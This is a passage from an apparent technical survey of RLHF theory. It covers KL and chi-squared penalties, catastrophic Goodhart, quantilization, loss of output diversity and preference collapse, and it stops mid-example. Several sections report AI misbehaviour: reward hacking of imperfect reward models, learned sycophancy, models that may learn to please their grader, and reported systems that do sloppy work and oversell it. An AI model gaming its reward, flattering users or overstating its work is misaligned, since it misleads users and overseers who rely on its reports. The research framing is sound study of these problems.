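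A strong penalty protects better than a weak one against errors that are extremely rare under the reference model. For a one-in-a-million answer to become as common as C in the target, its score has to exceed C's by β log(90,000), or about 11.4β. At β = 1 that would take an enormous scoring error, but the gap is only 1.1 points at β = 0.1 and about 0.01 at β = 0.001. There are so many possible texts that a reward model is likely to overrate some of them by those smaller amounts.

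### Catastrophic Goodhart

The penalty's protection also depends on how large the errors can get. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the reward U as the sum of the true value V and an error X, and ask when a KL penalty prevents optimization from increasing X alone. The answer depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed. Its distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

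lim_{x→∞} e^{tx} P(X > x) = ∞ for every t > 0

If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, as with a power law, and has a finite average, Kwa and colleagues prove that some model achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Their construction changes the reference model slightly, raising the combined probability of all outputs with a reward above some threshold t to c/t. Since each of these outputs scores more than t, they add at least c to the average. As t grows, these outputs become rarer and the KL divergence shrinks.

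The table shows the calculation for c = 10. In the power-law case, the original probability of an error above t is 1/t³. In the exponential case it is e^(−t), which is not heavy-tailed. In every row, the average error rises by at least 10.

| Threshold t | New probability of an error above t | KL with power-law errors | KL with exponential errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
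| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row of the power-law case, the model behaves exactly like the reference model in 99.999% of responses. In the rest, it produces text that the reward model overrates by more than a million points. This raises its average reward by more than 10 with a negligible penalty, but the responses are no more useful than before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. For a heavy-tailed reward, the normalizing sum Z is also infinite for any β, so the reward-tilted distribution does not exist.

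The conclusion that usefulness stays the same requires the true value to be light-tailed under the reference model, because a small KL divergence then allows only a small change in average value. If the true value is also heavy-tailed, there is no such guarantee. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier account of the result, notes that the average could even go to minus infinity.

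Kwa and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then average true value grows without limit as β approaches zero. This can fail without independence, which they think real reward models violate. In one of their examples, true value follows a standard bell curve. The reward has no error for very good and very bad answers, but for answers with a true value between −1 and 1, the error has a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value, yet nearly all of the highest scores go to mediocre answers.

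Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case applies. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly like bell curves, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These reward models therefore do not seem to have the heavy tails that the theorem requires, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

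Light tails have not prevented ordinary overoptimization. Earlier research that Kwa and colleagues cite found that optimizing a reward model too far makes responses worse by the true standard. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors depend on quality, and that the texts with the largest errors tend to be bad. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

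Capping the reward rules out heavy tails, which is sensible when extreme scores are always mistakes. But Kwa and colleagues point out that some real outcomes are heavy-tailed, such as profits from trading shares. An agent with a capped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### A different penalty

KL divergence is a weak defence here because it grows only with the logarithm of how much the model amplifies an output. In the second row of the table, outputs that had a probability of one in a billion now have a probability of 1%. The model has made them ten million times as common at a cost of 0.15. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend penalizing the chi-squared divergence instead:

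χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

The χ² divergence grows in proportion to the amplification. For the power-law errors, it is about 10,000 in the first row, 100,000 in the second and 100 million in the third. Making the errors rarer and more extreme therefore no longer avoids the penalty. By a standard inequality, the average of any quantity can rise by at most its standard deviation under the reference model times the square root of χ². So if χ² is small and the error has a finite variance, average error cannot rise much.

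Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the score and the true value are positively correlated among the reference model's responses. They define reward hacking as optimizing such a score and getting a lower true value than the reference model does. The four-answer example with D overrated at 4 fits this definition. When answers are weighted by their human proportions, the raters' scores have a correlation of 0.41 with true value, because the scores are right for 99% of answers, but optimizing at β = 0.25 produces mostly D.

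They prove that optimizing the score minus a suitable chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true value. The stronger the correlation, the weaker the penalty needs to be. In experiments on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and RLHF, penalizing the situations that a system's actions lead to gave better true results than penalizing individual actions in all four cases. Chi-squared was also generally less sensitive than KL to penalty strength. A comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a post that grew into Kwa and colleagues' paper, says that chi-squared "works where KL divergence doesn't".

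### Learning what pleases the judge

Even a small, consistent bias in the ratings is enough to make reward optimization go wrong. The kind of bias depends on who or what supplies the reward. Human raters tend to favour answers that agree with them. A program that checks whether code passes its tests gives full marks to code that passes by a trick. When another language model does the judging, a confident summary can hide unfinished work.

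Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear, and OpenAI's GPT-4o became notorious for it in 2025. Suppose 5% of a reference model's replies endorse a user's mistaken belief, and each gets a reward 0.4 higher than replies that correct the belief. Raters would prefer the endorsement in only 60% of comparisons. In the reward-tilted distribution, sycophantic replies make up 7% of the total at β = 1, 74% at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.05. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) found that training on human preferences tends to strengthen this behaviour. A KL penalty that would stop a model from producing one-in-a-million nonsense does little against sycophancy, which is already fairly common in the reference model.

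A model might learn a fixed habit of flattery, or it might learn to do whatever its grader seems to want. The second would be more worrying, because a developer who finds a habit can add ratings that discourage it. A model that tries to satisfy its grader could adapt to the new ratings and to whatever mistakes they contain.

People who use AI systems for difficult work have reported behaviour one would expect from such a model. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that do sloppy work and oversell it. The author says the problem is probably more common and more visible in their own use, which often involves hard tasks whose results are difficult to check. One would also expect a judge to make the most mistakes on such tasks during training. But people oversell their work too, so these observations cannot show how much of the behaviour comes from imitation.

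### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an intermediate method called quantilization. The abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer would rank the actions people might take by score, keep the top fraction q of the human distribution, and sample from those actions in proportion to how likely people are to take them, rather than look for the single most profitable one.

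No answer can then become more than 1/q times as common as it is among people. If p is the human distribution, Q is the quantilizer's and h(y) ≥ 0 is the harm done by answer y, the limit on expected harm follows directly:

Q(y) ≤ p(y)/q for every y

Σ_y Q(y) h(y) ≤ (1/q) Σ_y p(y) h(y)

The proof holds for any score, so even if the score were designed to pick out the most harmful answers, expected harm would be at most 1/q times the human level.

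With q = 0.1 and correct scores, the best tenth of the human distribution contains all the C answers (9%) and enough B answers to supply the remaining 1%. The quantilizer therefore gives C 90% of the time and B 10%, for a mean score of 2.9. If raters overrate D at 4, the best tenth consists of D and C, so D's share rises from 1% to 10%, the most that q = 0.1 allows. The average true value is then 2.2, which is better than the 1.42 for human proportions. The reward-tilted distribution at β = 0.25 does about equally well when the scores are right, but gives D 85% of the time when raters overrate it.

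A smaller q weakens the guarantee. At q = 0.01 with the same mistake, the quantilizer always gives D. Kwa and colleagues prove a related result about keeping only outputs whose score is above a threshold. If errors in the score are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, average true value returns to the reference model's level as the threshold rises, because nearly every output that passes does so because of its error.

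The main objection to quantilizing is that many small harms remain. With q = 0.1, a harm that occurs in 1% of human responses can rise to 10%. The bound is reassuring about disasters that people almost never cause, but much less so about careless or misleading advice, which people often give. The bound is also relative to the distribution the quantilizer samples from, which in practice is a model's imitation of people. If the imitation makes a one-in-a-million harm a hundred times too common, quantilizing with q = 0.1 can raise it to one in a thousand.

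The guarantee weakens over long tasks. If a system quantilizes each of ten decisions separately with q = 0.1, some sequences of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as common as they are among people. Keeping the original guarantee requires ranking whole plans, but people's complete plans for long tasks are hard to collect or imitate.

The limit also applies to excellent behaviour. With q = 0.1, an idea that people have once in a million attempts can appear at most once in 100,000, even if the score identifies it perfectly.

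## How much human diversity survives training, and why is it lost?

Most of the variety in people's answers is neither excellent nor harmful. People asked for a joke, a metaphor or an opinion give many acceptable replies, and chatbots usually vary less than people do. Researchers say a model has undergone mode collapse, or diversity collapse, when its responses to a prompt vary less than those of the people or model it was trained from. They attribute the collapse to raters' tastes, narrow fine-tuning data, and reward optimization, whose optimal solution can itself lack variety. It is harder to say how much human diversity is lost, because most studies compare a model with an earlier version of itself rather than with people.

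### The collision ratio

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, do compare models with people. They measure variety by the probability that two independent responses to the same prompt coincide:

C(p) = Σ_y p(y)²

In the four-answer example, two people give the same answer with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.09² + 0.01², or 0.46. That is as much variety as 1/0.46, or 2.2, equally common answers would have. The collision ratio R divides the model's collision probability by the human one:

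R = C(π) / C(p)

The ratio is above 1 when the model repeats itself more than people repeat one another, and below 1 when its answers are more varied than people's. A model that always gives A has a ratio of 2.2, and one that gives all four answers equally often has a ratio of 0.55.

A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give answers in the wrong proportions. For example, a model that swapped the shares of A and C, for proportions of 9/30/60/1, would have a ratio of 1. Reward optimization can also lower the ratio. The reward-tilted distribution at β = 1 has a ratio of 0.74, because the reward takes probability away from the dominant answer. C becomes dominant only with a weaker penalty, and at β = 0.25 the ratio is 1.9.

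Likelihood training limits how far the two collision probabilities can differ. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|C(p) − C(π)| ≤ √KL(p‖π)

The bound holds because a collision is an event defined on a pair of draws, so its probability under the model and under people can differ by at most the total variation distance between their distributions over pairs. By Pinsker's inequality, that distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence between them, and the divergence for pairs is twice that for single draws. The same bound holds if we replace the exact match with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

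As the forward KL approaches zero, the model's variety must therefore approach that of its target. But the bound is loose when the forward KL is large. The model with proportions 97/1/1/1 has a forward KL of 0.93, so the theorem allows a gap in collision probability of up to 0.96, twice the actual gap of 0.48. The bound can also be useless for long texts, because a forward KL of only 0.01 per token adds up to 1 over a hundred tokens, and a bound of 1 permits any collision probability.

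### Too little data can narrow a model or widen it

A model fitted to a small sample will miss the target, but theory does not fix the direction of the miss. If b(y) is the model's average error in the probability of answer y, over many repetitions of the training with fresh data, then Skobelev and colleagues show that the average gap is:

average C(π) − C(p) = variance + Σ_y b(y)² + 2 Σ_y p(y) b(y)

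The variance and the squared errors can only make the model narrower. Suppose a model copies the proportions in ten people's answers. Its probabilities are right on average, but every sample of ten overstates some answers, and the expected collision ratio is 1.12.

The last term can be positive or negative. Suppose a model starts by giving the four answers equally often and moves halfway to the human proportions. It then gives A 42.5% of the time and D 13%. The squared errors add 0.05 to its collision probability, but the last term subtracts 0.21 because the model gives the most common answer too rarely. The ratio is 0.66, so the model is too varied.

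Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of small models on artificial languages with known probabilities. Models that started from random weights were too varied at the smallest sample sizes and too narrow at most larger ones.

They then used three opinion surveys: the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies, and the World Values Survey. They gave four instruction-tuned models a description of a demographic group and a survey question, and compared the models' probabilities for the listed answers with the answers of respondents from that group. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which means their effective number of answers was typically between a third and two thirds of that for people.

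Fine-tuning on real respondents' answers brought the medians close to 1. Beyond about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. The fourth model, Qwen3.5-2B, had started closest to that level, but its ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.2 before more data brought it down.

Before fine-tuning, the results for computer programs were more mixed. The same four models wrote 32 solutions to each of some 2,600 programming problems. The median ratio of structural diversity in their programs to that in accepted human solutions ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with both Qwen models more varied than human programmers and both Gemma models less varied. Fine-tuning on human solutions moved all four ratios towards 1.

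These experiments strongly suggest that language models are not narrow by nature. Models that had already lost variety regained it through ordinary likelihood training on a few thousand answers from the population in question. But nobody has such data for most prompts, and even when the median is near 1, a model is still too narrow or too varied on many individual questions.

### Which stage of training narrows a model?

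An early controlled study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), attributed the loss to the reward stage. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, first by SFT and then by RLHF, and sampled 16 summaries per post from each version, for 500 posts. The RLHF version's summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning, though the two versions barely differed on a third measure, which counts logical contradictions between outputs. Summaries of different posts became only slightly less varied after RLHF.

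In a second task from the same study, following general instructions, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity, which they attributed to using measures designed for short outputs. They also found that diversity fell further when they raised the penalty strength β to keep the model closer to its more varied SFT version. At the optimum of the training objective, a large enough β must restore the SFT model's variety, so these models had probably not reached that optimum. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of whole outputs.

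More recent work follows single model families through every stage. Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a model to pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. It has the same reward-tilted optimum as penalized RLHF. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) studies three lines of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, all trained from the same base model. The Think line reasons before answering, the Instruct line answers directly, and the RL-Zero line skips SFT and DPO. Semantic diversity is the average distance in meaning between 16 responses to a prompt. The table gives its change as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks.

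| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of diversity in both full pipelines came from SFT, which is likelihood training. The Think line's SFT data was about 2.3 million worked answers from just two other models. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model and trained on text from more sources. It regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity, but DPO then removed much of it again. The responses said much the same thing as one another, though their vocabulary was at least as varied as before.

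In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) attributes the loss of diversity to DPO instead. Liu drew ten answers to each question in a test of common misconceptions and counted the questions on which all ten fell into a single group of similar answers. In one model family, the share of such questions was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. The total effect varied widely between families. The share rose from 1.0% to 28.5% between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, but was only 0.5% for Tulu 3, which had also gone through DPO. The share also depended on how the answers were grouped. On the full set of 790 questions, it was 40% when Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs and 79% when Liu grouped them by meaning.

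Some of the loss is welcome, because wrong answers are varied and training removes them. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses on tasks with checkable answers, between 57% and 64% of the drop in diversity remained in mathematics, compared with 83% in following exact formatting instructions and less than 10% on one of the programming tests. In story writing, which has no wrong answers to remove, the Think and Instruct models lost 63% of the base model's diversity, although another language model preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

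The base model is also a questionable standard for human diversity. Zucchet and Linderman found that pretrained models tend to put probability on things people would not write, so losing some of the base model's diversity could make a model more like people. The survey results suggest that instruction-tuned models often end up less diverse than people, but the percentages in the table don't measure how much human diversity survives.

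### Describing a distribution without sampling from it

A narrowed model may still contain information about the variety it no longer shows. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o to output A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. It gave A in all 200 calls. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. Raising a setting called temperature flattens a model's probabilities, but on some of these tasks one answer was so much more probable that a 70/30 split would have needed a temperature of about 17, and the maximum was 2.

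When asked to write the distribution down, the same model had an average error of 0.03, compared with 0.52 for plain sampling. Error here is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. The difference is less impressive than it looks because the tasks specified the distribution, so the model mostly just had to repeat it.

In a more telling test, on real opinions, Jang and colleagues had the model answer 100 questions from surveys of Americans as 100 different personas. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46 against the real survey results, compared with 0.22 when the model was asked in a single request, without personas, for the distribution of American answers. In a smaller check with 50 repeated calls, the model gave the same answer every time for 57% of persona and question pairs. Each persona specified only race, sex, age, education, income and party, and the many people who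 fit such a description do not all agree, though any one of them might answer as consistently as the model did.

OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, got worse at sampling at each stage of post-training. Its average error on artificial targets was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. The error also rose from 0.20 to 0.45 in a Mistral model whose developers describe its post-training as SFT without RLHF, so preference training can't be the only cause. More pretraining did no damage in Qwen2.5, where a version with additional training on code had an error of 0.17, slightly below the base model's 0.20. The instruction-tuned version had an error of 0.54.

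### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models narrow to similar answers, so using several models adds little variety. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests and scored each pair for similarity in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average was 0.71 to 0.82, and two models produced the same motto for a self-help page word for word. In the best-known example, most metaphors about time compared it to a river.

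*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues had used responses to unrelated requests as theirs, which are bound to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs already exceeded 0.8. The original pairs exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

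The critics also repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, followed by a long list of rarer images such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. The river's share was 90% in responses that the original researchers supplied from 43 other models. Of the twelve subjects tried, time produced some of the least varied responses, which made it an unusually favourable choice for showing uniformity. Neither group asked people for metaphors about time. Rivers are a very old image for it, and without a human sample nobody can tell how far 80% is above the human share.

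### Narrow data and narrow optima

Narrow fine-tuning data probably explain the losses of diversity at SFT, as they do the fall in entropy that Zucchet and Linderman saw in OLMo 2. Even millions of answers are a narrow target when they all come from two models.

Language models often write stories about a lighthouse keeper or a man called Elias. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced this pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. The model imitated its examples faithfully, but they were the wrong examples for producing stories as varied as people's.

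Training on text written by other models also makes it harder to tell which stage lost the diversity. One of the two teachers for Olmo's Think line was DeepSeek-R1, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning with a very small β. If reward optimization narrowed the teacher's outputs, SFT on those outputs narrows the student too, and a stage-by-stage comparison then wrongly attributes the loss to likelihood training. Shared teachers could also make different companies' models resemble one another, although Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of that resemblance open.

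Reward optimization alone can narrow a model. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that its optimum is concentrated when β is small. But the RL-Zero models kept 93% of their diversity despite having no KL penalty. They were also far from the optimum, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the Think model, and many of the 15 tasks were unrelated to what the reward measured. Rewards that came closer to specifying a single solution removed more variety. Models rewarded for working code kept 88% of their diversity, and those rewarded for following instructions kept 99%.

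### Typicality bias

The raters are a further possible cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text even when it is no better. Psychologists have found that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that they tend to judge text that is easy to read as truer and of higher quality. If raters share these tendencies, their scores contain a bonus for being typical. Zhang and colleagues model the bonus with the log-probability of a response under the reference model:

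r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real merit of the response and α is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the reward-tilted distribution gives:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp([r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y)]/β) = π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Frequency therefore counts twice, through the reference model and through the reward. When α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, which makes common answers more common and rare ones rarer.

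The effect is clearest when two answers are equally good. If B and C were equally good, training without the bias would keep their ratio from the reference model, with B 3.3 times as common as C. With α = 0.57, B becomes 6.6 times as common at β = 1 and about 3,200 times as common at β = 0.1, so C almost disappears despite being just as good.

With this bonus in the reward, lowering β no longer removes the influence of frequency, because it amplifies the bonus along with everything else in the reward. As β approaches zero, the model converges on the answer with the highest r_true + α log π_ref. However small β gets, an answer ten times as common as another still has an advantage of α log 10, or 1.3 points when α = 0.57. The raters' scores in the four-answer example would also need correcting. They put C two points ahead of A, but A is 6.7 times as common and so receives a larger bonus, which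 means C's true lead would be 3.1 points.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. The response to which a base model assigned higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

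These data support the sign of the effect well, but its interpretation is less certain. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity, organization or tone, and a base model may assign the clearer one a higher probability. Part of α would then reward quality rather than familiarity. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the fit used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. The value of 0.57 therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not predict how much diversity a particular chatbot will lose.

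The researchers' own measurements also suggest that raters account for only part of the loss. They scored the variety of poems written by a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 at successive stages of training. The base model scored 45.4, the model after SFT 20.8, and the model after DPO 10.8. More than half of the variety was therefore lost before the model was trained on any preference data. Typicality bias could explain the later halving. Liu's test of factual questions showed little loss at that stage in the same model family.

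Reward models may break ties in ways that no rater intended. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores matched the average human ratings less closely among responses that people considered about equally good. When β is very small, even a slight, arbitrary difference in score can eliminate one of two such responses.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

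If training has hidden variety rather than destroyed it, a different request might bring it back. In verbalized sampling, the method in Zhang and colleagues' paper of that name, the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with their probabilities. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to any request, which is one particular joke if the user asks for a joke but several jokes if the user asks for a distribution. The ICML 2026 version of *Verbalized Sampling* adds that such a request relieves the pressure to produce a single "typical" answer.

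The table gives average diversity scores over a range of commercial and open models, on a scale where 100 is the maximum.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of responses | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| A list with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one response at a time. Well over half of the gain came from asking for a list, which keeps earlier responses in the model's context so it can avoid repeating them. Also asking for probabilities added a smaller but consistent improvement. Human judges found the poems, stories and jokes more varied too. In the Tulu 3 model after DPO, the method recovered 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% when asking for one response at a time. The quality of the poems stayed about the same, though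 it fell somewhat for smaller models.

Karouzos and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that the loss cannot be addressed at inference time alone. They tested one change, stopping the Think models from reasoning before they answered, and found that it made the answers less accurate but no more varied. The two results are compatible because training narrows what a model does when asked for one answer, and removing the reasoning doesn't change that request. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changes to the prompt reliably increased diversity.

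The benefit extends to habits as specific as naming characters. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models write nearly 45,000 stories and measured the probability that two characters shared a name, which was 7.3% with ordinary prompts. Banning the most overused names mostly moved the repetition to other names. Having the models write stories with blanks for the names, and then propose several sets of names with probabilities, cut repetition by 89% on average. Keeping a running count of names already used lowered the probability to 0.4%. This greatly increases variety, but the rule against repetition does not take into account how often people choose each name.

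A more varied set of answers is therefore not always closer to what people would say. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a distribution over US states, the result closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text (a KL divergence of 0.12). These pretraining frequencies may differ from how often people would name each state. Models disagree about the distribution where the text gives less guidance. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models for the probabilities that various travellers would choose each of 300 American airports. The destinations each model rated most likely were stable across requests. But Llama models of different sizes agreed on the top five in fewer than 13% of cases, and changing the model altered the distribution more than changing the traveller did.

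## Should a model reproduce the proportions in which people disagree?

On questions of opinion, human answers vary because people disagree, so a model with as much variety as people has to reproduce some of the disagreement. Suppose raters compare two answers to such a question and split 51 to 49. The Bradley–Terry fit turns this into a reward gap of log(51/49), or 0.04. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the majority's answer has this share of the reward-tilted distribution:

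| Penalty strength β | Share of the majority's answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 98% |
| No penalty | 100% |

If two raters in a hundred changed sides, the share in the last row would fall from 100% to zero. The 51% in the first row also depends on the reference model giving both answers equally often. If it gave the minority's answer 90% of the time, the majority's answer would have a share of only 10% at β = 1.

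### Preference collapse and preference matching

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use "preference collapse" to mean that a model virtually ignores minority preferences. They show that collapse can occur even when the reward model predicts every split exactly, although other researchers had often blamed a poor reward model. It can happen because there is no penalty for departing from the reference model, or because the reference model is itself lopsided. If the reference model prefers one answer by 999 to 1, a 51/49 split among raters barely changes the result at β = 1.

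They found that such imbalances are common. When they sampled two responses from Llama-2-7B to the same prompt, one was usually far more probable than the other under the reference model, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since every extra token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1. However, comparing individual responses may overstate the neglect of minority views, because a view can have a large total probability even if each of its many wordings is improbable.

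Their remedy, preference matching, replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy:

maximize E_{y∼π}[r(y) − log π(y)]

If q(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ_y′ exp(r(y′)), the objective equals a constant minus KL(π‖q), so it is maximized when π = q. For two answers, q is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the model gives them 51% and 49% of the time. In the four-answer example, q is 9% A, 24% B, 67% C and 0.02% D. The objective is still a reverse KL, but its target no longer includes human frequency.

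Xiao and colleagues also prove that essentially no other bonus works. If the bonus is a function R of an answer's probability π, at the optimum r + R(π) + πR′(π) has the same value for every answer. Matching requires r to equal log π plus a constant. Together, these conditions give R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum. The bonus must also have a weight of exactly 1. A weight of 0.01, for example, would give the majority's answer 98% again.

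The method produced unnatural text when applied directly to language. Without a reference model, only the reward discourages nonsense, and the reward model never learned to score nonsense. OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, had a perplexity of 2,344 with this method, compared with about 7 after ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step.

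Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to text whose probability under the reference model exceeds a threshold, and keep the usual KL penalty for all other text. Frequency then determines which text counts as natural language, but not the proportions in which the model produces that text.

To test this version, they sampled pairs of responses and measured the KL divergence between the language model's relative probabilities for each pair and the reward model's. The divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. Even the lower figures are far from a match, since the divergence would be 0.69 if the reward model rated two responses equally and the language model put all its probability on one of them. On Llama-2-7B, entropy, a measure of variety, also fell from 1.05 to 0.79, and the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254.

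Preference matching also assumes that a split among raters reflects a difference in taste. If 10% of raters choose the worse answer by mistake, a model that matches them will also give that answer 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues therefore want matching only for prompts with no single correct answer.

### Comparing models with opinion surveys

Opinion polls provide human proportions to compare with a model's. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls to nine models. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, typically gave one option a probability above 99%. Its answers were closest to the most common views of liberals and moderates. It gave approval of Joe Biden a probability above 99%, but no large group of Americans approved of him at that rate. Each of the 60 demographic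 groups in the study was closer in its opinions to the general public than any of the models was.

A year later, *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after post-training. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the distance between the model's answers and Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and the distance from Japanese answers rose from 0.40 to 0.55. The distance between the two countries' answers was only 0.26.

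More recent studies find the same pattern when models give answers, but not when they describe what people think. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) used 59 Pew questions about the economy. In one test, each model answered in its own words as a survey participant, and another model sorted the answers into the poll's categories. In the other, the model estimated what percentage of people would choose each option. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real results. Giving every option an equal share would give a distance of 0.271.

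| Model | Sampled answers, base | Sampled answers, post-trained | Stated percentages, base | Stated percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made sampled answers much worse but improved stated percentages in two of the three pairs. Even the base models' sampled answers were hardly better than equal shares by this measure, although they did better on one that counts near misses as smaller errors. Claude Opus 4.6, which was given only the second test, scored 0.142.

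Post-trained models also exaggerated the differences between groups. When asked to answer as Democrats, Republicans, Protestants and so on, they roughly doubled the real differences, while base models shrank them to about 70% of their true size.

*Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared three models with the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. Human answers had an average entropy of 0.77. The models' own answer probabilities were much more concentrated, with entropies of 0.17 to 0.51, and the percentages they stated were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87. On 37% of questions, a model assigned the highest percentage for a country to one option but would give a different one when speaking for that country.

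Even a good score for stated percentages can be misleading. One model's percentages matched Mongolians' answers more closely than those of any other country but one, though it had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues point out that Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options, so a model that spreads its percentages evenly will match them even if it has learned nothing about Mongolia.

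### Raters with different standards

The data for a reward model usually don't show which raters share a point of view. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences raters but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda count even when raters have different standards. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating each of the others.

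Suppose 60% of raters want brevity and rank a short answer first, a medium one second and a long one last. The other 40% want detail but dislike rambling, so they rank the medium answer first, the long one second and the short one last.

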